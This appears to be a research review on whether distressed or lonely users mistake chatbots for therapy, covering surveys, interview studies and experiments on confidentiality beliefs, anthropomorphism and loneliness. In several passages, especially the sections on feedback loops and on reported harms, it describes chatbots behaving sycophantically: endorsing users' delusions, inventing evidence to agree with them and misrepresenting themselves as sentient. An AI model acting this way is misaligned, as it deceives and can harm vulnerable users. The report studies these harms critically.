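The theory concerns anthropomorphism, which need not lead to the care belief. A lonely man might feel that a companion chatbot is fond of him without supposing that it must keep his secrets. If loneliness strengthens the care belief through anthropomorphism, lonely users should credit the chatbot with more feeling, and those who do so should also be wrong more often about its duties and powers. In *Technological folie à deux*, Dohnány, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues (2026) acknowledge that there is little direct evidence for a related claim, that anthropomorphism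 makes people's beliefs easier to shift. They cite a study using general-knowledge questions in which seeing a chatbot as intelligent predicted shifts in belief better than seeing it as conscious.

### A chatbot that answers back

A chatbot's replies, unlike the wording of a consent form, depend on what the user has written. A user's mistake can therefore influence the replies, which can then influence the mistake. Dohnány and colleagues named their paper, first circulated in 2025, after *folie à deux*, a psychiatric condition in which two people share a delusion and reinforce it in each other.

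They trace the loop back to training. Developers adjust chatbots using people's ratings of replies, and people tend to rate agreement highly, so the chatbots learn to agree too readily, a fault known as sycophancy. When a user voices a suspicion, the chatbot supports it fluently and confidently, and the user becomes surer and expresses it more strongly in the next message. The chatbot generates each reply from the whole conversation so far, so its next reply goes further in the same direction. Meanwhile, the user may grow attached to the chatbot and spend less time with people who would disagree.

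The paper is mainly about paranoid beliefs and attachment, but the feedback loop it describes could also strengthen the belief that a chatbot is providing therapy. A user might write that it is good to have a therapist who is always awake. If the chatbot thanks them warmly and doesn't correct them, they have some reason to think "therapist" was the right word. They may then confide more and treat the next reply as clinical advice.

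There is good evidence that chatbots have been too agreeable. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (Moore, Anthis and colleagues, 2026) analysed conversations from 19 people who reported psychological harm from chatbots and whose logs contained signs of delusional thinking. More than 80% of the chatbots' messages showed markers of sycophancy, and 21.2% misrepresented the chatbot as sentient, so chatbots can supply false beliefs about themselves. However, these were unusually bad cases, and most of the participants whose chatbot is known were using GPT-4o, which OpenAI has since superseded.

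There is also evidence that users influence chatbots. Dohnány and colleagues simulated 300 conversations in which one copy of GPT-4o-mini played a worried employee and another played the chatbot. Each began with the employee asking whether colleagues had deliberately left them out of lunch. Over ten turns, paranoia in the employee's messages predicted paranoia in the chatbot's next reply (β = 0.45), and the chatbot's paranoia predicted the employee's almost as strongly (β = 0.37). The first result is evidence of how a real chatbot responds to paranoid messages, but no person took part, so the second doesn't show how people respond to a chatbot's paranoia.

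The most important link is the chatbot's effect on a real user. *The Dynamics of Delusion* (Mehta, Moore and colleagues, 2026) tested it with 390,447 messages from the logs of 19 users, drawn from much the same source as Moore's. A language model labelled whether each message endorsed a delusion, and the researchers then modelled how each message affected later ones. A model in which users and chatbots influenced each other fitted the logs much better than one in which chatbots had no effect on users. Users initially had a larger effect on chatbots than chatbots had on users, but it faded faster, and after about two turns the chatbots' effect was stronger.

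The chatbot's own earlier messages had the largest effect on average. Once it had endorsed a delusion, it tended to keep doing so. If the same holds when users mistake a chatbot for therapy, a chatbot that has accepted the role of therapist may keep playing it long after the user's remark that prompted it.

In these results, chatbots' delusional messages tend to come before users' delusional messages, even after allowing for what the users had already written. This is better evidence than a simple correlation but weaker than an experiment. If a user stops sleeping and becomes manic over a week, the illness might make their own messages stranger while their prompts draw stranger replies from the chatbot. Some of the effect attributed to the chatbot could then be due to the illness. The labels are also imperfect, since human raters disagreed with the language model on about a third of the user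 messages it flagged. And the labels record delusional statements, many of them about the chatbot being sentient, which are quite different from believing that it has a therapist's duties.

The claim that the loop is stronger in vulnerable people, which is the subject of this report, has the weakest support. Dohnány and colleagues give reasons to expect it. People with psychosis tend to form confident beliefs on little evidence, and socially anxious people may prefer a companion that can't reject them. Two members of the team also describe seeing similar patterns in patients at British mental health clinics. But the team says that much of its proposal is speculative, and the chat logs can't be used to test the claim because they contain no comparison group of less vulnerable users.

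The loop may not need a vulnerable user. In *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians*, Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2026) simulated a user who reasons perfectly from the evidence but doesn't know that the chatbot is agreeable. The user starts out undecided about a claim and voices an opinion. The chatbot replies with a piece of evidence, either picked impartially or chosen (and invented if necessary) to support that opinion. The user updates their belief and speaks again, for 100 rounds. Hardly any simulated users became 99% sure of something false when the chatbot was impartial, but half did when it always chose the agreeable reply. Warning users that the chatbot might be agreeable reduced the problem but did not remove it.

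In this model, users who start closer to the truth end up deluded less often. This suggests how distress might matter even if the loop works on everyone. Hope or thinking like a patient could make a distressed user lean towards the care belief from the start, and an agreeable chatbot would then strengthen that lean as it would in anyone else. Distressed users might also have more rounds of conversation.

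Mehta and colleagues consider it unethical to induce delusions in an experiment, and it would be hard to justify encouraging distressed people to believe in confidentiality that doesn't exist. But researchers could safely try to weaken the mistake instead, by giving half the users an ordinary chatbot and the other half one that gently corrects any remark treating it as a therapist. If the loop matters, the care belief should grow more among users of the ordinary chatbot. If vulnerability strengthens the loop, that difference should be largest among distressed users. An equal difference among distressed and other users would favour Chandra's account.

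### Effects in the opposite direction

Distress can also make people expect less. In the study by Wilhelm and colleagues, psychotherapy patients who were more depressed expected less improvement, and someone who thinks nothing will help has little reason to think a chatbot will. But hopelessness may not protect against the whole care belief. A person can be sure that talking is useless and still assume that what they say is confidential. Hopeless users might therefore rate the chatbot's competence low and still be as wrong as anyone about privacy and emergencies, but this is a guess.

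Loneliness has opposing effects too. *Older adults' social responses to AI virtual humans in digital kinship contexts* cites research linking it to alertness to social threats, and to distrust and withdrawal in face-to-face encounters. This wariness might carry over to chatbots, especially in people who suspect that a company is reading the conversation, and that suspicion would make them less likely to believe it is confidential. But much of the wariness is about rejection, and there is little risk of that with a chatbot, so the wariness may be weaker there.

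If these effects are strong, average differences between distressed and other users could be small even though distress changes what many people believe. Moderate distress might raise the rate of the care belief, and severe depression might lower it. Studies that put everyone above a distress cut-off into one group would miss this.

### Amplification, selection and reverse causation

If a survey finds many distressed people among those who hold the care belief, the explanation could be amplification, selection or reverse causation, in which the belief causes the distress.

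In this invented example, 200 of 1,000 people are distressed. Thirty percent of the distressed people and 15% of the rest use chatbots for personal problems, which gives 60 distressed users and 120 others. If 40% of each group of users hold the care belief, there are 24 distressed believers and 48 others. Through selection alone, distressed people make up a third of the believers but only a fifth of the population.

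Comparing rates among users, which are 40% in both groups, fixes this problem but does not rule out reverse causation. Suppose that over the next few months, 12 of the 48 believers who are not distressed become distressed because they thought they were already in therapy and put off looking for a therapist. If nobody else changes, 50% of distressed users now hold the belief (36 of 72), compared with 33% of the others (36 of 108). The table compares this with a case in which distress did make users more likely to hold the belief.

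| What happened (invented figures) | Distressed users who hold the belief | Other users who hold the belief | Share of believers who are distressed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selection only | 24 of 60 (40%) | 48 of 120 (40%) | 33% |
| Selection and amplification | 30 of 60 (50%) | 40 of 120 (33%) | 43% |
| Selection, then reverse causation | 36 of 72 (50%) | 36 of 108 (33%) | 50% |

A survey of users would find rates of 50% and 33% in each of the last two cases. Reverse causation is a realistic worry, because Dohnány and colleagues cite studies linking heavy chatbot use with loneliness and suggest relying on chatbots could slow a socially anxious person's recovery.

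A better study would recruit people who do not yet use a chatbot for personal problems, some distressed and some not, and give them all the same chatbot. Because participants would not choose whether to use it, that choice could not explain a difference between the groups. Researchers would ask about distress and each part of the care belief every month. A change in beliefs after a change in distress would favour amplification, and the opposite order would favour reverse causation. The order would not be conclusive, since losing a job could make someone distressed one month and change their beliefs the next by leaving them more time to talk to the chatbot.

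To deal with that, researchers could randomly offer some distressed users help that teaches them nothing about therapy, such as help with their debts. If their distress eases and they become less likely to hold the care belief than those who got no offer, distress was probably sustaining it. The researchers would have to keep surveying people who stopped using the chatbot, or the belief might seem to become less common only because people who held it had left. To test whether the belief contributes to distress, they could correct it in a random half of the users who hold it and see whether those users later become less distressed than the rest.

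## Do distressed users mistake chatbots for care more often?

Distressed people use chatbots for mental-health support more than others do, but there is little evidence on whether they are more often wrong about what a chatbot is. None of the studies below, including those from 2026, measured both distress and whether people mistook chatbots for care in the same participants. In interviews, some users wrongly assumed that the law protects their chatbot conversations as it protects therapy, but most understood that they were talking to software. Surveys link symptoms, suicidal thoughts, shame and a lack of access to therapy with heavier use of chatbots or higher ratings of them, but all of these links could exist without anyone mistaking a chatbot for a therapist.

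### What users in general believe

To tell whether distress makes people more likely to mistake chatbots for care, researchers need to know how often users in general make this mistake. The best evidence concerns confidentiality. For *Exploring User Security and Privacy Attitudes and Concerns*, researchers interviewed 21 American adults in August and September 2024. All of them used a chatbot such as ChatGPT for mental-health support at least once a month. The researchers left the word "privacy" out of their recruitment materials to avoid mainly attracting people who already worried about it.

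Seven of the 21 participants believed that HIPAA or similar health-privacy rules covered their conversations. One man reasoned that a chatbot with a database of research should come with the same procedures and laws. A woman who had signed confidentiality papers with therapists assumed that she had agreed to something similar when she accepted ChatGPT's terms. She had wanted a counsellor but couldn't afford one, though a single case can't show that this unmet need led to her assumption about confidentiality.

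Two thirds of the participants did not make this error, or at least did not voice it, although the paper's abstract gives the impression that participants in general did. Even if the 21 participants had been a random sample of users, a result of one in three would be compatible with a true rate between about 17% and 55%. Some of the remarks are also hard to classify. One man said he would expect chatbots to follow the same laws as counsellors, because health information is sensitive whoever receives it. He may have been describing what he thought the law was or what he thought it should be.

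Other participants were well informed, and some were cynical. One doubted that any law really protected her conversations, and another assumed the company behind ChatGPT probably sold them. Thirteen worried about employers, insurers or other outsiders seeing their chats, and ten withheld or disguised personal details. Seventeen had only a vague idea of what happened to their data. People who don't know where their conversations go don't yet have a false belief about it, but they may be easier to mislead.

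The researchers suggest that people in urgent need make "emergency privacy trade-offs", accepting a risk to their privacy in return for quick relief. This is an interpretation, because they did not measure how distressed anyone was. Making such a trade-off is also quite different from having the misconception. Seven participants who took no precautions acknowledged that sharing might harm them but cared more about feeling better now. Like the brain-stimulation patient who discounted the risks of surgery, they had some idea of the risk, even if they may have chosen badly.

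People can also confide in a chatbot without believing it cares about them. Cao, Laabadli and colleagues (2026) interviewed 21 American users in the summer of 2025 for *How Does Perceived Empathy From AI Chatbots Shape Users' Privacy Attitudes*. They chose only people who had felt empathy from a chatbot, so if feeling understood makes users think of a chatbot as a person, this group should have shown that effect. But almost all described the empathy as a programmed imitation, and most thought a chatbot could neither share their feelings nor care about them.

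Even so, almost all said they told a chatbot more when it seemed empathic, and some told it about grief and trauma. One man found it easier to confide in a computer program with no real empathy because he had nobody to feel embarrassed in front of. Researchers therefore shouldn't treat intimate disclosure as a sign that someone has mistaken a chatbot for a therapist.

A few participants did expect an empathic chatbot to protect them better. One saw Flourish as a chatbot meant for empathy and assumed its makers would give security high priority, whereas his conversations with ChatGPT might not be private. He was inferring a product's duties from its apparent purpose. This resembles the idea that a chatbot that sounds like a therapist makes users think of a therapist's rules, and it doesn't require believing that the chatbot has feelings. But Cao and colleagues use "a few" to mean less than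 a quarter of the participants, so at most five people said anything like this.

Song, Pendse and colleagues (2024), in *The Typing Cure*, interviewed another 21 people, from every inhabited continent. Eighteen reported psychiatric or developmental diagnoses, some of them self-diagnosed. Depression, anxiety, ADHD and autism were common. Most participants understood that chatbots generate language after training on large amounts of text. One man trusted advice from friends and family more than ChatGPT's because ChatGPT "is not responsible for its solutions or suggestions", and he correctly identified the duty that a chatbot lacks. But some participants believed that their chatbot was sentient, including a woman who said her first experience of love came from it.

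A Brazilian participant shows why answers about confidentiality are hard to interpret. His therapist had revealed his secrets, and he liked chatbots because they would "never tell your secrets". He was too confident about that, but he trusted the chatbot because he thought it was unlike a therapist. He compared it to an online forum for confessions, and said that a therapist who heard about a crime might call the police. If a survey asked only whether chatbots keep secrets, he would give the same answer as the woman who assumed she had signed a therapist's confidentiality agreement, although only she thought a chatbot had a therapist's duties.

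These interviews show that people with mental-health conditions can understand chatbots well. But Song's team recruited partly from forums for chatbot enthusiasts, and several participants worked in technology, so the interviews don't establish whether people with these conditions understand chatbots as well as everyone else does.

Larger surveys have measured beliefs less directly. Park, Brown and colleagues (2025), in *AI Chatbots or Human Therapists?*, asked 1,155 American students and 651 American adults which roles AI tools play in mental-health support. About 10% of the students and 30% of the adults chose "therapist substitute", while more than three quarters of each group chose "informational resource". The 30% may include adults who don't hold the care belief, since someone who can't afford therapy might call a chatbot a substitute while knowing that it is a poor one. Respondents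 rated therapists above AI for emotional support and for tailoring advice. According to the paper's results, they also worried more about privacy and reliability with AI than with therapists, though its abstract reports no difference on either.

The survey also found that people who doubted AI's reliability were less inclined to use it for their mental health. Users therefore probably think better of chatbots than non-users do, whether or not they are distressed. If distress drives some doubters to use a chatbot anyway, distressed users could seem better informed than other users, just as desperate volunteers could in a clinical trial.

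Amat-Lefort, Yazan and colleagues (2026), in *From Chatbots to Confidants*, surveyed 4,641 people in the United States and six European countries. Those who had used chatbots for emotional support gave them an average trust rating of about 3.8 out of 5. The rating covers confidentiality, the handling of sensitive data, honesty, credibility and how clearly a chatbot communicates its limits. A high score could therefore come from someone who thinks ChatGPT is usually truthful but doesn't believe it is private.

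The questionnaire asked people to place themselves on a ten-step ladder of social standing. People who put themselves at the top gave chatbots the highest trust ratings. After adjustment for country, age and other characteristics, people on the lowest three steps trusted chatbots slightly less than people on the seventh. This counts against the idea that hardship of any kind makes people trust chatbots more, but it is only weak evidence about distress, because the questionnaire had no section on distress and low social standing isn't the same thing.

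### Symptoms, suicidal thoughts and heavy use

The clearest evidence on distress comes from *Help-Seeking in the Age of AI* (Ueda, Birnbaum and colleagues, 2026), which surveyed 1,805 American adults aged 18 to 49 in October 2025. The sample came from a commercial online panel, so it may not represent the country, but the invitation did not mention AI and shouldn't have particularly attracted AI enthusiasts. About 35% of respondents said they used AI tools to discuss or deal with mental-health concerns on at least one day in a typical week.

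People with moderate to severe symptoms on a four-question screen for depression and anxiety had 1.71 times the odds of using AI for their mental health compared with people without such symptoms, after the researchers adjusted for age, income, past therapy and other characteristics. If 30% of people without such symptoms used AI this way, an odds ratio of 1.71 would mean that about 42% of people with them did.

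People who had thought about killing themselves at least sometimes in the past year were about as likely as others to use AI for their mental health (odds ratio 1.03). But they had 2.42 times the odds of being heavy users, who talked to AI about their mental health every day or for long periods on several days a week. Only 99 people were heavy users, so the estimate is imprecise, with a plausible range of about 1.5 to 3.9. The survey also can't show whether the suicidal thoughts or the heavy use came first.

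These figures describe what people do, and they would be the same if every respondent knew exactly what a chatbot was. Someone who often has headaches buys more aspirin without being mistaken about aspirin. A person who lies awake with suicidal thoughts has more reason than most to want a reply at three in the morning. Ueda and colleagues think people with symptoms probably use AI more because they have more to discuss, which would be selection rather than amplification.

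Another part of the survey came closer to measuring beliefs. Respondents rated how useful, healthy and satisfying it would be to seek help from AI and from a human professional, using nine pairs of adjectives on a seven-point scale. Half imagined having a general mental-health concern, and half imagined having suicidal thoughts. On average, the first group rated the professional 1.7 points higher than AI, and the second group rated the professional 2.0 points higher.

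People with suicidal thoughts did not rate AI significantly differently from other people. This is some evidence that suicidal thoughts don't make people more likely to mistake chatbots for care, at least where the mistake concerns competence. But the ratings measure how useful people think a chatbot would be, not whether they think it has a therapist's training, keeps conversations confidential or can send help. The paper also doesn't compare the ratings of people with and without symptoms of depression or anxiety, though the researchers have the data to do so.

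Heavy users were the only group who rated AI as highly as a professional, and only for a general concern. The 56 heavy users who imagined a general concern rated AI 5.6 on average and professionals 5.3, a difference that could easily be chance. Heavy users who imagined having suicidal thoughts still preferred the professional. This suggests that many of them don't see a chatbot as a full replacement for a therapist, particularly when their life might be in danger. But the samples were small, and different people answered about each concern.

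The survey also covered a possible consequence of the misconception, seeing a professional less often. Among the 511 AI users who had ever seen a mental-health professional, 28% said they had seen one less often since they started using AI. This included 26% of those with symptoms and 30% of those without, and 30% of those with suicidal thoughts and 28% of those without. If distress led people to accept a chatbot as therapy, we would expect distressed users to have cut back more than others, and these figures don't consistently show that. However, the paper reports no statistical test of the differences, and distressed people also have stronger reasons to keep seeing a therapist, which could hide an effect.

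Heavy users were also more likely to report fewer visits (51%, compared with 24% of lighter users). Some may have replaced their therapist with a chatbot, while others may have turned to one after therapy ended for another reason.

Past therapy complicates any comparison between distressed users and others. People who had seen a professional had about twice the odds of using AI for their mental health. Knowing what a therapist does could keep them from mistaking a chatbot for care, or they could expect the same things from a chatbot as from a therapist, as did the woman who remembered signing confidentiality papers. Distressed people are presumably more likely to have been in therapy, so a study that ignored past therapy could confuse its effects with those of distress.

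A survey of this size could fill the gap in the evidence with one factual question. It could ask whether the law makes a ChatGPT conversation as confidential as a therapy session. If a third of non-distressed users and 44% of distressed users wrongly said yes, a survey of 640 users, half of them distressed, would have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. With 21 interviewees, the difference would have to be more than 50 percentage points to give the same chance. The three interview studies could therefore have missed even a large effect of distress.

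### Shame, lack of access and feeling helped

Some people have reasons to want a chatbot that don't depend on how ill they are. In *Talking to a Human as an Attitudinal Barrier*, Stamatis, Wolfe and colleagues (2026) surveyed users of Ash, a chatbot built for mental health. Of the 1,261 people who completed the survey, they analysed the 395 who had written something codable about therapy or their reasons for avoiding it. Two of the researchers, including the lead author, work for Slingshot AI, which makes Ash, so they have an interest in the results. The respondents also probably like Ash more than average, since they kept using it and answered its makers' emails.

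The team read the comments and noted whether each person mentioned shame or stigma, trouble getting access to a therapist (such as a waiting list), or cost. They compared these notes with how much people believed Ash could help their mental health, on a scale from 1 to 5. People who mentioned shame or stigma rated Ash 0.45 points higher than those who did not, and people who mentioned trouble with access rated it 0.31 points higher. Mentioning cost made no significant difference. These three barriers, along with age, gender and comfort in talking about mental health, explained less than 6% of the variation in ratings.

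How much people cared about getting better accounted for about 9% of the variation in ratings, compared with about 3% for shame. Each step up on a five-point scale of importance went with a rating 0.34 points higher. That is smaller than the figure for shame, but two people could differ by several steps on importance, whereas a person either mentioned shame or did not. People who badly want to recover may be more hopeful about whatever help they have. They may also put more effort into using Ash and get more out of it.

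These ratings are estimates of benefit, not measures of the care belief. Any error in them is therefore an error about how much the user benefits, and some of the high ratings may be right. Someone who can't bring themselves to tell another person about their erectile dysfunction or their debts may benefit more from software than from a therapist they would lie to. An app that is available immediately also helps someone facing a three-month wait for therapy more than someone with an appointment in a few days.

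The link with shame also has a measurement problem. Among people who had been in therapy, those who mentioned shame rated Ash 0.62 points higher than those who didn't. Among people who had never been, the difference was almost zero. Stamatis and colleagues suggest that shame can persist after people start therapy and make a chatbot more appealing. But the two groups answered different questions. People who had never been in therapy explained why they hadn't tried it, while people who had been could add any thoughts they had about mental-health professionals. Those in the second group who chose to write about feeling judged may have been the ones with the worst experiences of therapy, so almost anything might have seemed better to them.

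The results for cost are the most informative about people with no alternative. People who couldn't afford therapy had 70% more sessions with Ash than people who did not mention cost, but they did not rate it significantly higher. Their ratings should have been higher if having no alternative made people persuade themselves that a chatbot was proper care. It seems that people can rely on a chatbot because they have little else without exaggerating how good it is. However, people who mentioned poor access to therapists both used Ash more and rated it higher, so the evidence is mixed.

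Users of general-purpose chatbots also distinguish between finding a chatbot helpful and considering it suitable care. *Exploring Real-World Use of AI Chatbots for Mental Health Support* covers 349 Belgians who had used chatbots, mostly ChatGPT, for their mental health. Of the 276 recruited from the general public, about 80% found the conversations helpful, but only 45% would recommend chatbots to others for this purpose. Among the 73 psychology students, just over half found chatbots helpful and only 18% would recommend them, perhaps because their course had taught them to value professional help.

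The researchers also measured working alliance, or therapeutic alliance. On a scale from 6 to 42, where 24 is neutral, the students averaged 26.4 and the general public 29.1. People with a stronger alliance used chatbots more often, but the correlations were modest (0.36 for students and 0.26 for the general public). As in the Therabot trial, a high rating is not evidence of a false belief. The survey didn't measure symptoms, so it can't show whether distressed users felt a stronger alliance than others.

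More than 80% of the general-public sample were in psychological treatment or had been in the past. Of those in treatment at the time, 64% had not told their therapist that they talked to a chatbot about their mental health. Some may have been embarrassed, and others may have thought it too trivial to mention. As a result, the therapist, who is best placed to notice when a client mistakes a chatbot for care, often doesn't know that the client uses one.

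### Reports of delusions and other harms

The most alarming evidence comes from reports by people who believe a chatbot damaged their mental health or that of someone close to them. In *Delusions and Harms Associated With AI Chatbot Use*, Morrin, Soundararajan and colleagues (2026) analysed 185 such reports, which a support group called the Human Line Project collected through its website between August 2025 and February 2026. Users wrote 95 of them, and relatives, partners, friends or others wrote the rest. Clinicians judged that 102 described delusions, and that in 50 of those the chatbot had endorsed the person's beliefs. Many reports described isolation, broken relationships or lost jobs, and four described a suicide.

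Distress was common in these accounts. More than half of the people who wrote about themselves (52 of 95) reported an earlier psychiatric diagnosis. But this doesn't show that distressed users are at greater risk, because nobody knows how many similar people used chatbots without coming to harm. Morrin and colleagues cite a figure of 900 million weekly ChatGPT users. People with a diagnosis are also more likely to talk to chatbots about their mental health, and may be more likely to find a support group and report what happened. The team warns against using the reports to estimate how common such harm is or to conclude that chatbots caused it.

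The raters also suspected that about 45% of the reports described the first appearance of a mental illness. If they were right, many of the people affected had no earlier illness that a safeguard could have identified. However, the raters often disagreed about this, and relatives may not know someone's full psychiatric history.

Among the 102 reports with delusions, the most common theme was that the AI was conscious, which appeared in 47. Others involved religious missions or scientific discoveries. Most of the delusions did not involve mistaking the chatbot for care.

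The questions may have affected which beliefs people described. The form for relatives and friends included a question about whether the person had said that the AI was conscious, alive or real. It had none about whether the person thought the conversations were confidential or expected the chatbot to get help in an emergency. In the California lawsuit, a man is alleged to have described his suicidal plans expecting a human to review them. A false belief like that would have appeared in the responses only if someone happened to mention it.

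## Do lonely users believe more of what a chatbot seems to offer?

Lonely people may be a little quicker than others to see a chatbot as a friend, but there is no good evidence that they are more likely to mistake one for a therapist. Early studies suggested that loneliness leads people to anthropomorphize, but a much larger replication found little evidence of this. In the most relevant chatbot experiment, seeing more of a mind in the chatbot was associated with wanting company but not with loneliness itself. Most other studies of companion chatbots measure whether they make people more or less lonely, not how loneliness affects what people believe about them.

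### Gadgets, pets and robots

The psychologists who proposed the three-factor theory of anthropomorphism were also the first to test its claim about loneliness. *Creating Social Connection Through Inferential Reproduction* (Epley, Akalis and colleagues, 2008) reports three studies. In the first, chronically lonely people attributed more human qualities to gadgets than other people did. In the other two, the researchers made some participants feel lonely, which strengthened their belief in supernatural beings in one study and led them to see pets as more human in the other. Bad mood in general did not seem to explain the results, so loneliness may work differently from other kinds of distress.

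Loneliness is the proposed cause in all three studies. Only the first was about technology, and it found a correlation, which something else about lonely people could explain. The other two were experiments that manipulated loneliness, but they did not involve machines.

Bartz, Tchalova and Fenerci (2016), in *Reminders of Social Connection Can Attenuate Anthropomorphism*, again found a correlation between loneliness and anthropomorphism, this time in a larger sample of 178 people, using gadgets such as an alarm clock that rolls away from the sleeper. People also anthropomorphized less after thinking about a close, supportive relationship. This is better evidence of cause, because the researchers decided who got the reminder. However, attachment anxiety, a tendency to worry about losing the people one is close to, predicted anthropomorphism more strongly than loneliness did. Christoforakos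 and Diefenbach (2022), in *Technology as a Social Companion?*, cite a review of six studies with 1,314 participants that also found a moderate link between attachment anxiety and anthropomorphism, though the reviewers thought the studies were of poor quality.

A later, much larger study found weak or no support for the correlation with loneliness. *Insufficient evidence of a positive association between chronic loneliness and anthropomorphism* (Xiao, Elsherif and colleagues, 2024) repeated the correlational part of the 2008 work with 885 Americans, after reviewers had approved the plan. A sample of that size has an 80% chance of detecting a correlation as small as 0.09, so any real link with these measures is probably very small. In *Weak-to-no evidence for a positive link between loneliness and anthropomorphism*, the editor's verdict on the study, Chambers (2024) calls it a non-replication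 and adds that later attempts to induce loneliness had produced mixed results.

We may not learn much about chatbots from the replication, though. According to *Reply to PCIRR S2 decision letter reviews #750*, many answers were at the bottom of the scale, and measures meant to capture the same tendency barely agreed with each other. The replication also used the original gadgets, which were out of date by then. If hardly anyone credits an alarm clock with intentions, loneliness can't make much difference. It might make more difference with a chatbot that asks how someone's day went.

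Other results are mixed. In *Differential relationships between autistic traits and anthropomorphic tendencies*, loneliness had a correlation of 0.22 with adults' current anthropomorphism, which would account for about 5% of the variation. The correlation fell to 0.08 when the score included what people remembered from childhood. ISPR's *Study: Loneliness affects judgments about whether faces are real or artificial* (2014) describes an experiment in which researchers told some people that a questionnaire predicted a solitary future for them. These people judged more part-artificial faces to be alive than did people who were told to expect lasting friendships.

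*Loneliness makes the heart grow fonder (of robots)* (Eyssel and Reich, 2013), a two-page conference paper, came closest to studying chatbots. People who wrote about a time when they had felt lonely then anthropomorphized a robot more. But *Social connectedness amplifies the tendency to attribute human traits to robots* (Hedrih, 2023) describes three studies in China that found the opposite, that people who felt more connected to others saw robots as more human.

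Loneliness may therefore have a small effect on anthropomorphism, or none, and none of these studies asked about anything like a chatbot's duties.

### Three weeks with Replika

Guingrich and Graziano (2025) tested the idea with a real companion chatbot in *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use*. They randomly assigned 183 adults to spend at least ten minutes a day for 21 days either chatting with Replika or playing word games such as Wordle. Of the 155 who finished, 78 had been assigned to Replika. Because participants didn't choose Replika themselves, the results can't be due to the kind of person who downloads it.

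On the first day, before they knew which task they would get, participants filled in a 20-item loneliness scale with statements such as "I lack companionship". They also rated how much they wanted company, support and someone to talk to at that moment. After one, two and three weeks, they rated whether the chatbot could feel things such as pain and love, whether it was conscious, whether it could plan or remember, and how humanlike it seemed.

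Loneliness on the first day did not predict how much people anthropomorphized the chatbot (ρ = 0.03), but the desire for company did (ρ = 0.40). The same desire did not predict how people saw the word games (ρ = 0.07). People who want company seem more inclined to see a mind in something that talks to them, but not in everything.

People can be lonely without wanting company at that moment, like a widower who has got used to an empty house, or want company without being lonely in general, like a student in her first week away from home. Guingrich and Graziano suggest that earlier experiments on loneliness may have created a desire for company instead. Christoforakos and Diefenbach's smartphone experiments are consistent with this. In the first (159 people), participants who were keener to socialise also saw their phones as more humanlike. But they answered both questions at about the same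 time, so either could have influenced the other.

The Replika study can't rule out a modest link with loneliness, because with 78 people, a correlation of 0.03 is compatible with a true value anywhere between about −0.2 and 0.25. It also doesn't prove that wanting company causes anthropomorphism, because the researchers measured that desire but did not change it. Someone who wants support right now may also be distressed. In one exploratory analysis, people with more mental-health problems anthropomorphized the chatbot more, but that analysis fitted 20 predictors to 78 people, and the link disappeared in a more cautious analysis.

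People who anthropomorphized the chatbot more reported that talking to it had a larger effect on their social lives and relationships (ρ = 0.52), mostly for the better. But they did not score differently on a separate questionnaire about their social lives, so some of them may have overestimated how much the chatbot had helped. Participants who were lonelier, more neurotic and in worse mental health did not report larger effects.

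Guingrich and Graziano also found that after three weeks, the chatbot group was no more or less lonely than the group that had played word games. Four weeks after the study ended, 22% of the chatbot users who replied had kept using Replika at all, while 62% of the word-game players had kept playing. Volunteers who get a companion chatbot from a researcher may care about it less than people who go looking for one.

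None of the 22 questions about the chatbot was about whether it kept secrets, had to act in the user's interest or could send help. Some can't show that a user is mistaken, since software can store what a user has typed and so, in a sense, remember it.

### Loneliness as a result of using chatbots

*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports a larger experiment in which loneliness was an outcome. The researchers, from MIT and OpenAI, asked 981 people to talk to ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for four weeks. They randomly assigned each person to text or one of two voices, and to personal, impersonal or open-ended conversations.

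Participants were very slightly less lonely at the end, but the study had no group without a chatbot, so the time of year might explain the change. People who talked for longer each day ended up lonelier and more emotionally dependent on the chatbot than their scores at the start would predict. But participants largely chose how long to talk, and someone having a bad month might talk more because of it.

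The results most relevant to belief come from questions asked at the end of the study. People who trusted ChatGPT more were more dependent on it (β = 0.13), as were people who saw it as a friend (β = 0.04) or thought it shared their emotions (β = 0.04). The team offers these results as leads for later research, since dependence could as easily lead to trust as result from it. The analysis used initial loneliness only to adjust the final loneliness scores, so we can't tell from it whether lonelier people came to trust the chatbot more.

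*Living with AI Companions* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) followed people for longer and looked at well-being instead of loneliness. It surveyed 1,182 users of Character.AI, a platform where people talk to invented characters, and surveyed 439 of them again about a year later. People who used it heavily at the start tended to still use it heavily at follow-up. People who used it more at follow-up spent less time with others in person, and people who spent less time with others had lower well-being.

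Zhang and colleagues think chatbots may displace human company. The indirect effects they report are small, at around −0.02 (standardised). They also measured chatbot use, time with other people and well-being in the same follow-up survey, so someone might have turned to Character.AI because they had lost touch with friends during the year. Almost two thirds of the original users did not complete the follow-up, and their experiences may have been different.

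In contrast, there is evidence that companion chatbots reduce loneliness, at least in the short run. Zhang and colleagues cite work by De Freitas and colleagues that found this, and other studies in which users said that chatbots gave them emotional support or made them feel heard. Both sets of findings could be right, because an hour with a chatbot might relieve someone's loneliness that evening but, if repeated for a year, take up time they would have spent with friends.

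Either way, these results concern how chatbots affect people. Relief might make some users more willing to believe that a chatbot is looking after them, but researchers would have to ask about that belief separately.

### Feeling close to something without a mind

Many people feel close to a chatbot without being convinced that it feels anything. In *Self-Expansion Through AI*, Sahandi and Banks (2026) analysed a survey of 467 British and American adults who talked to chatbots socially. About three quarters used general-purpose chatbots such as ChatGPT. The researchers sorted the users into five groups by how close they felt to the chatbot, what they used it for and how much they thought it could feel.

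The closest group, 6.5% of the sample, felt strongly connected to the chatbot (an average of 6.7 out of 7) but was undecided overall about whether it could have feelings (3.9). These are averages, so some people in the group may still have been sure that their chatbot loved them.

This closest group was also the least lonely, averaging 2.6 out of 7. The loneliest group, at 4.1, treated the chatbot most like an object and credited it with almost no feelings. We would expect the opposite if lonely people saw more of a mind in chatbots, although the second-loneliest group did rate the chatbot's feelings fairly high. Group membership accounted for only 4% of the variation in loneliness. Sahandi and Banks treated loneliness as an outcome, but they surveyed each person only once, so a bond with a chatbot might ease loneliness, or lonely people might find it harder to form one.

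The same survey gives a rough measure of whether people saw the chatbot as a therapist, because participants named its role in their lives. Overall, 31% chose something like therapist, mentor, adviser or teacher, and these roles were about equally common in all five groups (30% to 37%). Roles such as friend or partner rose from 28% in the most detached group to 65% in the closest. People who feel closer to a chatbot therefore seem more likely to call it a friend or partner, but not particularly more likely to call it a therapist.

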